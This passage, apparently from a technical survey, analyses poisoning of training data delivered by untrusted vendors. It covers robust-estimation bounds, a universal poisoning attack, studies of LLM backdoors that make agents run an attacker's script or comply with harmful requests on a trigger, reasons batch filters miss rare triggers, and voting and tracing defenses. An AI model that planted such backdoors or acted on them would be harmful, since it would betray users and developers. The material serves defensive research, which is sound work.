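Suppose 20 vendors send 10,000 records each, and one vendor's batch contains 200 poisoned records, a fraction α = 0.02. The theory has no category for this vendor, but it can be made to fit the model in two ways.

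The developer can count a partly compromised vendor as hostile, since an adversary who controls a whole batch can leave most of it unchanged. The hostile share is then ε = 0.05, and the error from hostile sources is of order ε/√n = 0.0005. However, the theory's guarantees no longer cover the vendor's 9,800 good records, and a filter may discard them. Losing them hardly matters if the other 19 vendors have similar data, but it does if this is the only vendor of Portuguese messages.

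Achieving the rate ε/√n also requires a good method. Tian and colleagues prove that several popular ways to estimate the mean of Gaussian data in d dimensions, including some that give each source an outlier score, can have an error of order ε√(d/n). With 100 dimensions, that is ten times ε/√n.

Alternatively, the developer can count the vendor as honest, with a deviation of η = 0.02. This adds 0.02 to the error bound, because η is the largest deviation of any honest source, so one vendor's poisoned records weaken the guarantee as much as if every vendor deviated by 0.02. Plain pooling gives a better guarantee here. Only 200 of the 200,000 records are bad, so no frequency can be off by more than 0.001, apart from sampling error.

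If a share ε of the vendors each have a share α of bad records, pooling all the records adds an error of at most εα, while treating those vendors as hostile adds about ε/√n, where n is the number of records in each batch. Ignoring constants, pooling is better when α is below 1/√n, which is 1% for batches of 10,000. A hostile vendor trying to blend in with honest ones can't shift its frequencies by much more than 1/√n.

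Suppose all 20 deliveries contain 2% poisoned records. If we count every affected vendor as hostile, then ε = 1 and the theory gives no guarantee. If we instead count them all as honest, the error is 0.02, the same as from pooling the deliveries.

When vendors differ in how corrupted they are, the analysis can use both labels. Suppose 16 vendors are clean, three have 1% bad records and one has 30%. If only the worst vendor counts as hostile, the bound is of order 0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.0105. If all four count as hostile, it is of order 0.002. Each extra hostile vendor adds only 1/(N√n) = 0.0005 to the bound, so it helps to count even slightly corrupted vendors as hostile, as long as the hostile vendors remain a minority. The developer doesn't have to know which vendors are hostile, although some algorithms need an upper limit on ε as an input.

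### Small changes at some of the suppliers

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) defines *(k, p)-poisoning*, an attack that lies between these two labels. The adversary picks k of the N suppliers (k counts suppliers here, not categories). Whenever one of them is due to supply a record, the adversary may replace that supplier's honest distribution with any other within total variation distance p, chosen using all the records sent so far. Setting p = 1 gives the adversary full control of k suppliers, while setting k = N with a small p lets it tamper slightly with every supplier. A small p can describe an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion or who controls only part of a supplier's process.

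Small changes to single records can add up, so a batch can be easy to tell from an honest one even when every record in it is close to honest, as with the coin that lands heads 51% of the time.

The same researchers gave the main result in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2019). Take any training procedure and any bad outcome, such as a finished model that misclassifies one particular message. If the outcome has probability μ without an attack, some (k, p)-poisoning attack raises it to about

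μ^(1 − pk/N).

The attack needs samples from the suppliers' honest distributions and works as follows.

1. When the adversary controls the next record, it draws a candidate from the supplier's honest distribution.
2. It simulates the rest of the data collection and the training, and checks whether the resulting model has the flaw.
3. If so, it submits the candidate. Otherwise it draws another one.

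If p is below 1, the adversary does this for only a share p of the chosen suppliers' records. Every record it submits is one the supplier could have sent honestly, with the same label, so a developer who inspects records one at a time will find nothing wrong.

The formula follows from a short argument. If the adversary controlled every record, this procedure would produce only datasets that lead to the flaw, each 1/μ times as often as before. If the adversary instead controls each record with probability q = pk/N, each of those datasets becomes at least (1/μ)^q times as likely on average, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Their total probability was μ, so it is now at least μ·(1/μ)^q = μ^(1 − q).

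The table applies the formula to a flaw that occurs in 1% of training runs without an attack.

| Suppliers altered | p | pk/N | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.05% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.26% |
| 1 of 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.26% |
| 4 of 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 10 of 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |

The formula gives the same result whether an attacker alters 5% of every supplier's data or fully controls one supplier in 20, because it depends only on the product pk/N (εα in the notation used here). Batch filters treat these two cases very differently, but this attack works without making any batch look odd.

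The result is consistent with the theorems on untrusted batches, even though it covers every learner, including those with filters. As Mahloujifar and colleagues explain, the attack can only amplify a failure that already has some chance of happening. Suppose the failure is an error above a theorem's bound. With enough data, its probability without an attack might be one in a million. An attacker with full control of four out of 20 suppliers can use this method to raise that to at least 16 in a million, which is still negligible. A theorem that allows a small failure probability under attack can therefore still hold.

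Failure on one chosen message is a different matter, because the theorems limit only the average error.

The universal attack does little to raise average error. In the 2018 paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues guarantee an increase of pk/(2N) times the variance of the model's error between training runs. If the error typically varies by two percentage points, the variance is 0.0004, and at pk/N = 0.05 the guaranteed increase is 0.00001. The effect is small because the attack only selects among honest-looking datasets, most of which lead to similar models. Attacks designed for a particular learner can do more damage.

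### Bad records in every honest batch

A hacker might read an honest vendor's batch before deciding what to edit. Allowing honest sources a deviation of η doesn't cover this, because those sources still draw their records independently. Aliakbarpour and colleagues model this stronger attack for records that are vectors of d numbers with variance at most 1 in every direction. All sources first draw honest records. An adversary then reads all of them, completely rewrites a share ε of the batches, and replaces a share α of the records in each remaining batch.

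In categorical data, these edits can't change any frequency in an honest batch by more than α, but a single edited record in numerical data can move a batch's average by any amount. The adversary can also aim its edits at rare records, as it can in strong contamination of a single dataset.

Two simple methods are inadequate. Running a robust estimator on the pooled records gives an error of order √(ε + α), which is large when many vendors are hostile. Cleaning each batch separately can reduce the error to √α, but only if each batch has at least about d/α records. For 20-dimensional records and α = 0.001, that is about 20,000 records per vendor.

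Aliakbarpour and colleagues combine both levels in one sum-of-squares program, which imposes two conditions at once.

1. In each batch that the program trusts, it keeps at least (1 − α)n records. The selected records together must have a variance of at most 2 in every direction.
2. It trusts at least (1 − ε)N batches, and the averages of their cleaned records must have a variance of at most 1/n + α/ε in every direction.

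If ε + 5α is below 1/18, the error is of order √α, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The total number of records must be at least d/α, up to constant and logarithmic factors, but a single batch can be much smaller than d.

The second condition allows more variance than the 1/n that clean batches would need. With a limit of α/ε, the hostile vendors can shift the overall mean by at most about √α, by the same reasoning as for clean batches. This shift is no more than the unavoidable error from the bad records in honest batches.

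For example, suppose one vendor in 50 is hostile (ε = 0.02) and each honest batch of 10,000 records contains 10 bad ones (α = 0.001). Ignoring constants, the pooled method has an error of 0.145 and the two-level method has an error of √α = 0.032. If the honest batches were clean, the error from the hostile vendors would be √(ε/n) = 0.0014. The 10 bad records in each honest batch therefore cause 22 times as much error as the hostile vendors.

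Reducing the bad records from 10 to one still leaves an error of 0.01, seven times the hostile vendors' contribution. Aliakbarpour and colleagues note that if every honest batch has at least one bad record, α is at least 1/n and √α always exceeds √(ε/n). In this example, a developer would gain more from halving the bad records in ordinary deliveries than from finding the hostile vendors.

The limit of √α comes from the rare-value trick described earlier. If one record in 1,000 is a refund request for 31.6 and the rest are zero, the mean is 0.032. A batch of 10,000 contains only about 10 such requests, so the adversary can replace them with zeros in every batch. (Some batches have more than 10 by chance. Making the requests somewhat rarer fixes this and changes the result only by a constant factor.)

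The damage is smaller for category shares. Bad records inside honest batches add an error of about α = 0.001, which is still five times the ε/√n = 0.0002 that the hostile vendors add.

The theorem's condition is strict. With one hostile vendor among 20, ε is 0.05 and α must be below about 0.0011, or 11 bad records per delivery. With two hostile vendors among 20, the theorem doesn't apply. Even when no vendor is hostile, α must be below 1/90, so the theorem doesn't cover deliveries in which 2% of the records are poisoned.

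### When some records are known to be cleaner

A developer may have a rough idea of how clean each supplier is, perhaps from earlier deliveries. Chaudhuri and colleagues use this kind of information. When each record's probability of corruption is known and the data lie within a bounded range, the best possible squared error is, up to constants,

min over t of 1/N(t) + t²,

multiplied by the square of the range. N(t) is the number of records, not batches, whose corruption probability is at most t. The first term is the sampling error from using only those records, and the second is the bias that corruption can add to them.

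Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean records and can add 90,000 from cheaper vendors.

| Corruption rate of the other 90,000 | Clean records only | All records |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| 5% | 0.0001 | 0.00251 |

The minimum squared error is 0.0001 in both cases, and the developer reaches it by ignoring the cheaper records. Adding nine times as much data reduces the error only if that data's corruption rate is below 0.95%, so at 1% it doesn't help. At 0.5%, using all the records lowers the squared error to 0.000035.

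The dirtier records are of little use for the same reason that pooled data are. If an adversary controls each toss with probability 1%, no number of tosses is enough to distinguish a coin that lands heads 49.5% of the time from one that lands heads 50.5% of the time, so the learner has to rely on clean tosses.

A sharp cutoff is only within a constant factor of optimal, and Chaudhuri and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that gives cleaner records more weight. In the example with 1% corruption, the weights that minimize their error bound give the 90,000 dirtier records 24% of the total weight and lower the bound by 24% compared with using clean records alone. At 5% corruption, the dirtier records get about 1% of the weight and the bound improves by about 1%. The guarantees hold as long as the developer's estimates of the corruption rates are right to within a constant factor.

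The model's main weakness when applied to data vendors is that it assumes records become corrupted independently. That assumption suits spam scattered through a web crawl, but not a break-in, which can affect a whole delivery at once.

Suppose the 90,000 records come from nine vendors and each vendor has a 1% chance of being hacked. Each record then has a 1% chance of being corrupted, as in the first row of the table, but all nine deliveries are clean with probability 91%. If one vendor is hacked, a tenth of all the data is hostile and the squared error of a plain average can be around 0.01. The expected squared error is about 0.001, nine times the 0.00011 in the table. Batches help in this case because, with one hostile source among ten, a batch filter reduces the error from hostile data to order ε/√n = 0.001, or 0.000001 when squared.

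### Choosing what counts as a source

Many vendors collect data through subcontractors. If a vendor tells the developer which subcontractor supplied each record, the developer can treat each subcontractor as a separate source, and a partly corrupted vendor may turn out to be several clean sources and one hostile one.

Let each of N vendors have s subcontractors that supply n/s records each. Suppose a share ε of the vendors are compromised, each through a single subcontractor. With subcontractors as sources, the hostile share falls to ε/s and the batch size to n/s. The error from hostile data becomes

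(ε/s)/√(n/s) = (1/√s)·ε/√n,

so it falls by a factor of √s. If the corruption instead reaches all s subcontractors of each compromised vendor, the hostile share is still ε but the batches are smaller. The error is then

ε/√(n/s) = √s·ε/√n,

which is √s times larger. In general, if b of the s subcontractors are bad, the error changes by a factor of b/√s, and splitting helps when b is less than √s.

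The table applies this to 20 vendors with 10,000 records and ten subcontractors each, ignoring constants.

| Compromised vendors | Bad subcontractors in each | Error with vendors as sources | Error with subcontractors as sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0006 |
| 4 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| 4 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0063 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 of 10 | no guarantee | 0.0032 |

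The benefit is greatest in the last row, where every vendor has one bad subcontractor. Comparing vendors is useless in that case because none of them is clean, but comparing subcontractors works because nine-tenths of them are clean.

If splitting continues until every record is its own source, the result is the same as pooling. Then s = n and b = αn, so the condition b < √s becomes α < 1/√n. This is the same cutoff as in the earlier comparison between pooling a vendor's records and treating the vendor as hostile.

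The gain is smaller for averages of numbers with heavy tails. If only the variance is bounded, the error from hostile data is of order √(ε/n), and dividing both ε and n by s leaves it unchanged. In the first row of the table, the error would be 0.0045 before and after the split, and it would rise to 0.014 if all ten subcontractors were bad. Ng and colleagues derived rates for the cases in between. With a bounded moment of order 2.5, splitting lowers the error in the first row from 0.0020 to 0.0015 instead of 0.0006, because rare large values become the main threat.

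Splitting can also make honest sources look more different from one another. Suppose each vendor gets a tenth of its messages from a Portuguese subcontractor and the rest from English ones. The vendors all have the same mix, so η is zero. But after the split, each Portuguese subcontractor is at a total variation distance of at least 0.9 from that mix, and a filter would probably reject it.

Smaller batches also make individual sources harder to judge. The pairwise filter for classifiers had a cutoff of about 0.115 for 20 vendors with 10,000 records each. For 200 subcontractors with 1,000 records each, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 0.42, so a subcontractor could flip a third of its labels and still pass.

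Finally, the split depends on information from the vendor. A hostile vendor can spread its bad records across all ten subcontractors or invent subcontractors, which leads to the case shown in the third row of the table. A developer should therefore split a vendor's data only along lines it can check independently, such as the web addresses of the original pages.

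## Poisoning aimed at rare inputs

The theorems on untrusted batches limit average error (Assumption 5), which a backdoor with a rare trigger barely affects. The attacker only needs to supply enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the trigger, and for large language models that number can be very small.

### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, but they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random text, to teach the model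 to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Poisoning the largest model took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. At the normal amount of training text, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

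The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the average damage to a model's performance on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. They proved that the exponent would generally be 2 if the training loss depended smoothly on that share. Ten times as much clean data, with the same amount of poison, would then cut the average damage by a factor of about 100. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they think may be due to heavy tails in training. With the predicted or the measured exponents, more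 clean data reduces average damage, but it didn't stop the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments with one simple backdoor, so other behaviors may need more. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

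### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a backdoor survives clean post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script.

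When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, with a rate of 10.5% for the largest agent. Ordinary capability tests showed no sign of either backdoor.

With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still triggered the backdoor on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 0% without the string. This was a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents gave 0.8%, so the exact rates at these low levels mean little. Still, the backdoor had become much weaker, which suggests that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor in a finished agent.

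An outsider who plants documents on the public web has to get them past developers' web-text filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. At that rate, an outsider would have to plant comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus, while a hostile vendor can put 250 documents directly into the data it delivers.

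### What a batch filter would see

Suppose each of ten vendors delivers one million documents, and one vendor is hostile, so ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000,000. The hostile vendor includes 250 documents with a trigger phrase that appears in no other delivery.

The filter of Jain and Orlitsky gives a batch a corruption score of zero on a feature if the batch's share is close enough to the median. The threshold is

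3√(ln(6e/ε)/n) = 3√(ln(163)/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0068,

or about 6,800 documents. The median share is zero and the hostile vendor's share is 0.00025, so its batch scores zero. The vendor could include 27 times as many poisoned documents and still score zero.

A fixed number of poisoned documents is harder to detect in a larger batch. The threshold is about 6.8√n documents for a batch of n, so the 250 documents would exceed it only in a batch of fewer than about 1,360.

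The filter's variance comparison also misses the phrase, because it measures the difference between the actual and expected variances, not their ratio. The actual variance is 225 times the expected one, but the difference is only 0.0000000056. The proof allows honest batches a difference of about 0.000003, more than 500 times as much.

Better constants wouldn't solve this. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound of ε/√(2n) on the L1 error is 0.00007 here. If all ten deliveries are pooled without any filter, the poison adds an L1 error of only 0.00005. An estimate that includes all 250 poisoned documents can therefore have an L1 error as low as any algorithm can guarantee.

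### Testing a phrase against its own base rate

The filter misses the trigger because it uses one threshold for every feature, which has to be wide enough for features that appear in half of all documents. Counts of rare features vary much less. The table shows how much 250 extra documents would stand out in a batch of one million if the test were scaled to each feature's normal frequency.

| Normal frequency | Expected count | Standard deviation | 250 extra documents, in standard deviations |
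|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 250 |

A developer who knew which phrase to test would therefore catch the vendor easily. Without that knowledge, the developer has to search every phrase in the data. Chance alone would almost never produce 250 copies of a phrase that normally appears once, even among trillions of phrases. But honest vendors also supply different text. A newspaper archive contains columnists' names and standard notices that appear hundreds of times in its own delivery and nowhere else, and each would look like a trigger.

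The trigger may not be a fixed phrase. The file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues worked just as well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents. Someone counting exact paths would miss the pattern, and searching for the company's name alone would also turn up a lot of clean text.

A developer might instead train a small test model on each vendor's delivery and look for strange behavior. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues show in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) how this can fail. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise,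 even though none of the training data contained a German word.

Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training has no reason to link German to the name in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German influence. In a simple regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1/(1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)),

where P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The factor q is 1 when the clean tasks match the poisoned ones and 0 when they are unrelated. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises it to 0.76.

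A delivery can pass a test when checked alone and still create a backdoor once the developer pools it with honest data. In this experiment, the clean data had to resemble the poison closely, and adding only general instruction data produced no German answers. The effect also needed about 500 poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues studied small models and mostly fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether this happens in pretraining.

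### A vote with one model per supplier

A different kind of guarantee covers individual predictions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method in which the developer divides the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part and has them vote. Adding or deleting one record affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Levine and Feizi assign records to parts by hashing each record's content. A developer worried about vendors can make each vendor's delivery a part instead. With 15 vendors there are 15 classifiers, and a hostile vendor can change only one vote. Each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. The prediction therefore stays the same if the number of hostile vendors is at most half the original lead.

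| Votes for "spam" | Votes for "not spam" | Lead | Hostile vendors tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 7 |
| 13 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 11 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

If the vote is 11 to 4 for "spam", changing three votes leaves "spam" ahead by 8 to 7, while changing four reverses the result. The developer can use the table even if some of the votes are already corrupted. If no more than three vendors are hostile, clean data from them would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only changes caused by poisoning.

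The guarantee also covers messages that contain a trigger. If one vendor plants a backdoor, only that vendor's classifier learns it, and the other 14 can outvote that classifier. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the attacker can't succeed by adding the trigger to a message without also poisoning training data.

The proof assumes that a single bad record can give the attacker complete control of a classifier's vote, so a vendor with 250 poisoned documents counts the same as one whose entire delivery is false. This removes the need for Assumption 4, provided that the bad records stay within a few vendors. If every vendor has delivered some poisoned records, the attacker could control all 15 votes and there is no guarantee.

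Dividing the data by vendor keeps one vendor's 250 poisoned documents in a single part. If a hash function spread them over 15 parts instead, each part would receive about 17 of them, and the attacker could control every vote.

The guarantee holds even when honest vendors have different data, but the vote is useful only if their data is similar. If only one vendor supplies Portuguese messages, the other 14 classifiers will classify them poorly and may outvote the one trained on Portuguese messages.

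### What the vote costs

Each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certificate is the number of training images that can be inserted or deleted with the correct answer still guaranteed on half of the test images. The last column is the number of parts times the training time for one part.

| Dataset and number of parts | One classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate | GPU minutes |
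|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 396 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 810 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 145 |

More parts allow a larger lead in principle, but they also make each classifier weaker. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certificate. The method does much better when an attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can learn from all the images while using only its own share of the labels. With 50 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 90.9%, and the certificate reached its maximum of 25 changed labels.

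Suppose 15 vendors supply equal amounts of data and a separate model is trained on each vendor's share. One pass over all the data then takes about as much compute as it would for a single model of the same size. Running the system takes 15 times as much compute as running a single model, because all 15 models process every message.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each record to train several classifiers, assigned in a fixed pattern. There may be little room for further improvement. According to the *lethal dose conjecture*, if a learner needs at least m clean records to make an accurate prediction, a dataset of M records can tolerate only about M/m poisoned ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient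 learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

### Voting with language models

Voting is harder with language models because they generate text one token at a time, and changing an early token can change everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The guarantee for a passage is then only as strong as the weakest guarantee among its tokens.

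Ghitu and Wicker also certify a less strict guarantee, that poisoning can't produce one particular harmful output. Suppose 15 models vote on the next token, with eight votes for A, five for B and two for a harmful token. Two hostile vendors could change the result from A to B, but it would take four to make the harmful token win, since three could at best produce a three-way tie.

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The models then voted on which software tool to use for each request. Their vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to produce a different valid tool call. But running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per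 answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but still require the extra computation.

They also trained models on people's preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts and 10% of it poisoned. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and voting reduced this to 5.7%. The formal guarantees were much weaker. With up to nine altered examples, the basic method could guarantee an average of less than one token of an answer against any change.

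These tests used fine-tuning or small models, and they split the data into parts that didn't correspond to suppliers. The consensus method of Narang and colleagues does train one model per dataset, but it also uses only fine-tuning. There seems to be no published test of voting by supplier in pretraining, where each supplier would need enough text to train a capable language model on its own.

### Tracing a fault to its source

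If a backdoor gets through, a developer may notice a bad answer and want to know which supplier caused it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this, designed for organizations that train a model together and use cryptography to keep their data private. The basic idea also works for a developer who can read the data.

1. During training, the system stores compressed gradients for the training records at several points.
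2. When someone reports a misclassified input, the system computes the gradient for that input and its wrong label.
3. It measures how closely each training record's gradient points in the same direction. A close match means that training on the record pushed the model toward the wrong answer.
4. It combines the scores of each supplier's most relevant records and ranks the suppliers.

Using only the most relevant records matters when poison is rare. If 250 poisoned documents score 0.5 and the other 999,750 score zero, the average score is 0.000125 over the whole delivery but 0.5 over the top 100.

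Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten attacks, using four datasets of images, text and malware. They report that it identified the responsible suppliers even at low poisoning rates and when the attacker spread the poison over several suppliers. An earlier method, Camel, removes the approximate influence of one supplier's data at a time and checks whether the error disappears. This works when one supplier is responsible. But if two suppliers hold copies of the same poison, the error remains when either one's data is removed, so Camel identifies neither.

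Clarke and colleagues' experiments suggest that removal tests could also lead investigators to blame an honest vendor. If one such vendor supplied all the clean examples that made the backdoor work, removing its data could make the backdoor disappear too. UTrace might avoid this mistake because it looks for records that push the model toward the bad answer, but Rose and colleagues didn't test such a case.

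More recent work traces errors in systems that look up documents while answering a question. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 13% when the system retrieves five documents. With ten documents, the detection rate rises to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 58%. Tracing a training fault means searching millions of records instead of ten, and an honest supplier could lose its contract because of a false alarm.

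All these tracing methods need a bad answer to start from. A developer who never encounters the trigger has nothing to trace.

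## Licensed datasets and vendors with shared origins

Most examples so far have ten or twenty vendors of equal size, each with its own data. A developer that licenses text, images or code may have only a handful of vendors, and several of them may have bought their data from the same source. Kleinberg and colleagues expect such vendors to become more important as good human-written data grows scarce.

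### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company obtained private datasets of text, images, video and audio from third parties. It doesn't name the suppliers or give their number, or state how much data each provided. It gives quantities only in broad bands, such as "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text from all sources combined.

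The EU doesn't require much more. Its template consists largely of yes-or-no questions and size bands, according to Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency*. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* reports that if providers didn't license a private dataset from rightsholders, they have to list it only if it is already publicly known. California also has a disclosure law, but Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets in response.

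More companies now publish the EU summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five by January 12, 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since found 80 and lists 46 models without one. In August, the lab assessed 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* and found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a licensed archive contains the same pages as a developer's own crawl.

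Press reports of licensing deals don't fill the gap, because a partnership doesn't always involve delivering data. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list for news publishers, and its recent additions in October included Google's partnerships with Reach and CNN. OpenAI says its own partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to non-public archives, or both.

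It is also hard to estimate how often someone tampers with licensed data. The NSA and its partners illustrate poisoning with public web datasets, whose content outsiders can change. A licensed archive would be harder for outsiders to reach, but a buyer who discovered tampering might have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

### Five vendors of very different sizes

With five vendors, each hostile vendor adds 20 percentage points to the hostile share ε, so even one exceeds the limit in several of the theorems. The table shows how many vendors a developer needs to keep one hostile vendor within each theorem's limit.

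| Method | Limit on ε | Vendors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant, category shares | below 1/900 | 901 |
| Kamath and colleagues, category shares | below 1/20 | 21 |
| Aliakbarpour and colleagues, means with some bad records in honest batches | below 1/18 | 19 |
| Qiao, classification | 1/10 | 10 |
| Jain and Orlitsky, category shares | 0.4 | 3 |
| Konstantinov and colleagues, classification | below 1/2 | 3 |

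These figures cover only the limit on ε. Jain and Orlitsky's filter also needs enough batches to compare, about 47 for three categories at ε = 0.2, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Five vendors are too few for it, which leaves the pairwise filter of Konstantinov and colleagues.

Vendors are also hard to weight when they deliver unequal volumes. Suppose the five vendors deliver 900,000, 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 records. If each vendor gets one vote, the four small ones can outvote the large one, and the developer then loses 90% of its data. Weighting votes by record count instead lets the large vendor decide every outcome.

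Cutting the deliveries into 100 batches of 10,000 records doesn't help, because 90 of the batches would come from one company and a single break-in there would raise ε to 0.9. The earlier result on unequal batches doesn't help either, because it requires many sources of similar size.

### Three vendors, one archive

A vendor may resell material it bought or copied from someone else. If several vendors include the same poisoned website, their batches will all contain the poison and appear to corroborate each other.

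Suppose seven vendors, A to G, each deliver 10,000 labeled messages. A, B and C bought theirs from the same archive, while the other four collected their own. In every delivery, 15% of the messages are copies of an investment offer, which honest sources label "spam". An attacker breaks into the archive and changes those labels to "not spam".

The pairwise filter accepts a vendor if its batch is close to at least half of the others, here three of six. Two batches count as close if the distance between them is within a cutoff of about 0.107. Batches that label the offer differently are at least 0.15 apart, so they don't count as close.

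| Compromised | Close neighbors of A, B and C | Close neighbors of D | Close neighbors of E, F and G | Vendors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archive | 2 each | 3 | 3 each | D, E, F, G |
| The archive and D | 3 each | 3 | 2 each | A, B, C, D |

In the first case the filter works perfectly. In the second, the attacker gains control of four of the seven vendors with only two break-ins, and the filter keeps those four and rejects every honest one. A classifier trained on the remaining data learns to label the offer as not spam and misclassifies 15% of messages.

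Suppose each of the seven vendors has a 5% chance of being compromised. If all seven were independent, an attacker would control a majority in about one in 5,200 cases. If A, B and C can be compromised only together, through the archive, that rises to about one in 108, even though each vendor's own risk is still 5%.

Voting with one classifier per vendor has the same weakness. When all seven classifiers agree, the vote can tolerate three hostile vendors, but a compromised archive would account for all three.

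### Counting origins instead of vendors

A developer who knows about the archive can merge A, B and C into one source. That leaves five sources, and the filter requires each to have two close neighbors among the other four. If the archive and D are both compromised, E, F and G have two close neighbors each and pass. The merged source and D have only one each, so the filter rejects them.

Merging can give an attacker a majority that it would not otherwise have had. If D, E and F are hostile and the archive is clean, merging raises the hostile share from 3/7 to 3/5. But at a 5% risk per source, merging lowers the chance of a hostile majority from 1 in 108 to about 1 in 860.

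Vendors usually share only part of their material. If they label each record with its origin, the developer can treat the shared archive as one source and each vendor's own material as a separate source. The seven vendors then become up to eight sources, and an attacker who controls the archive and D controls two of them. As with subcontractors, the developer needs some way to check the labels.

Duplicate records can reveal that vendors share a supplier, if the developer notes which vendors have records in common before deleting the copies. The NSA and its partners already advise developers to look for duplicates and near-duplicates, using methods such as hashing, clustering and fuzzy matching, because repeated records can distort training.

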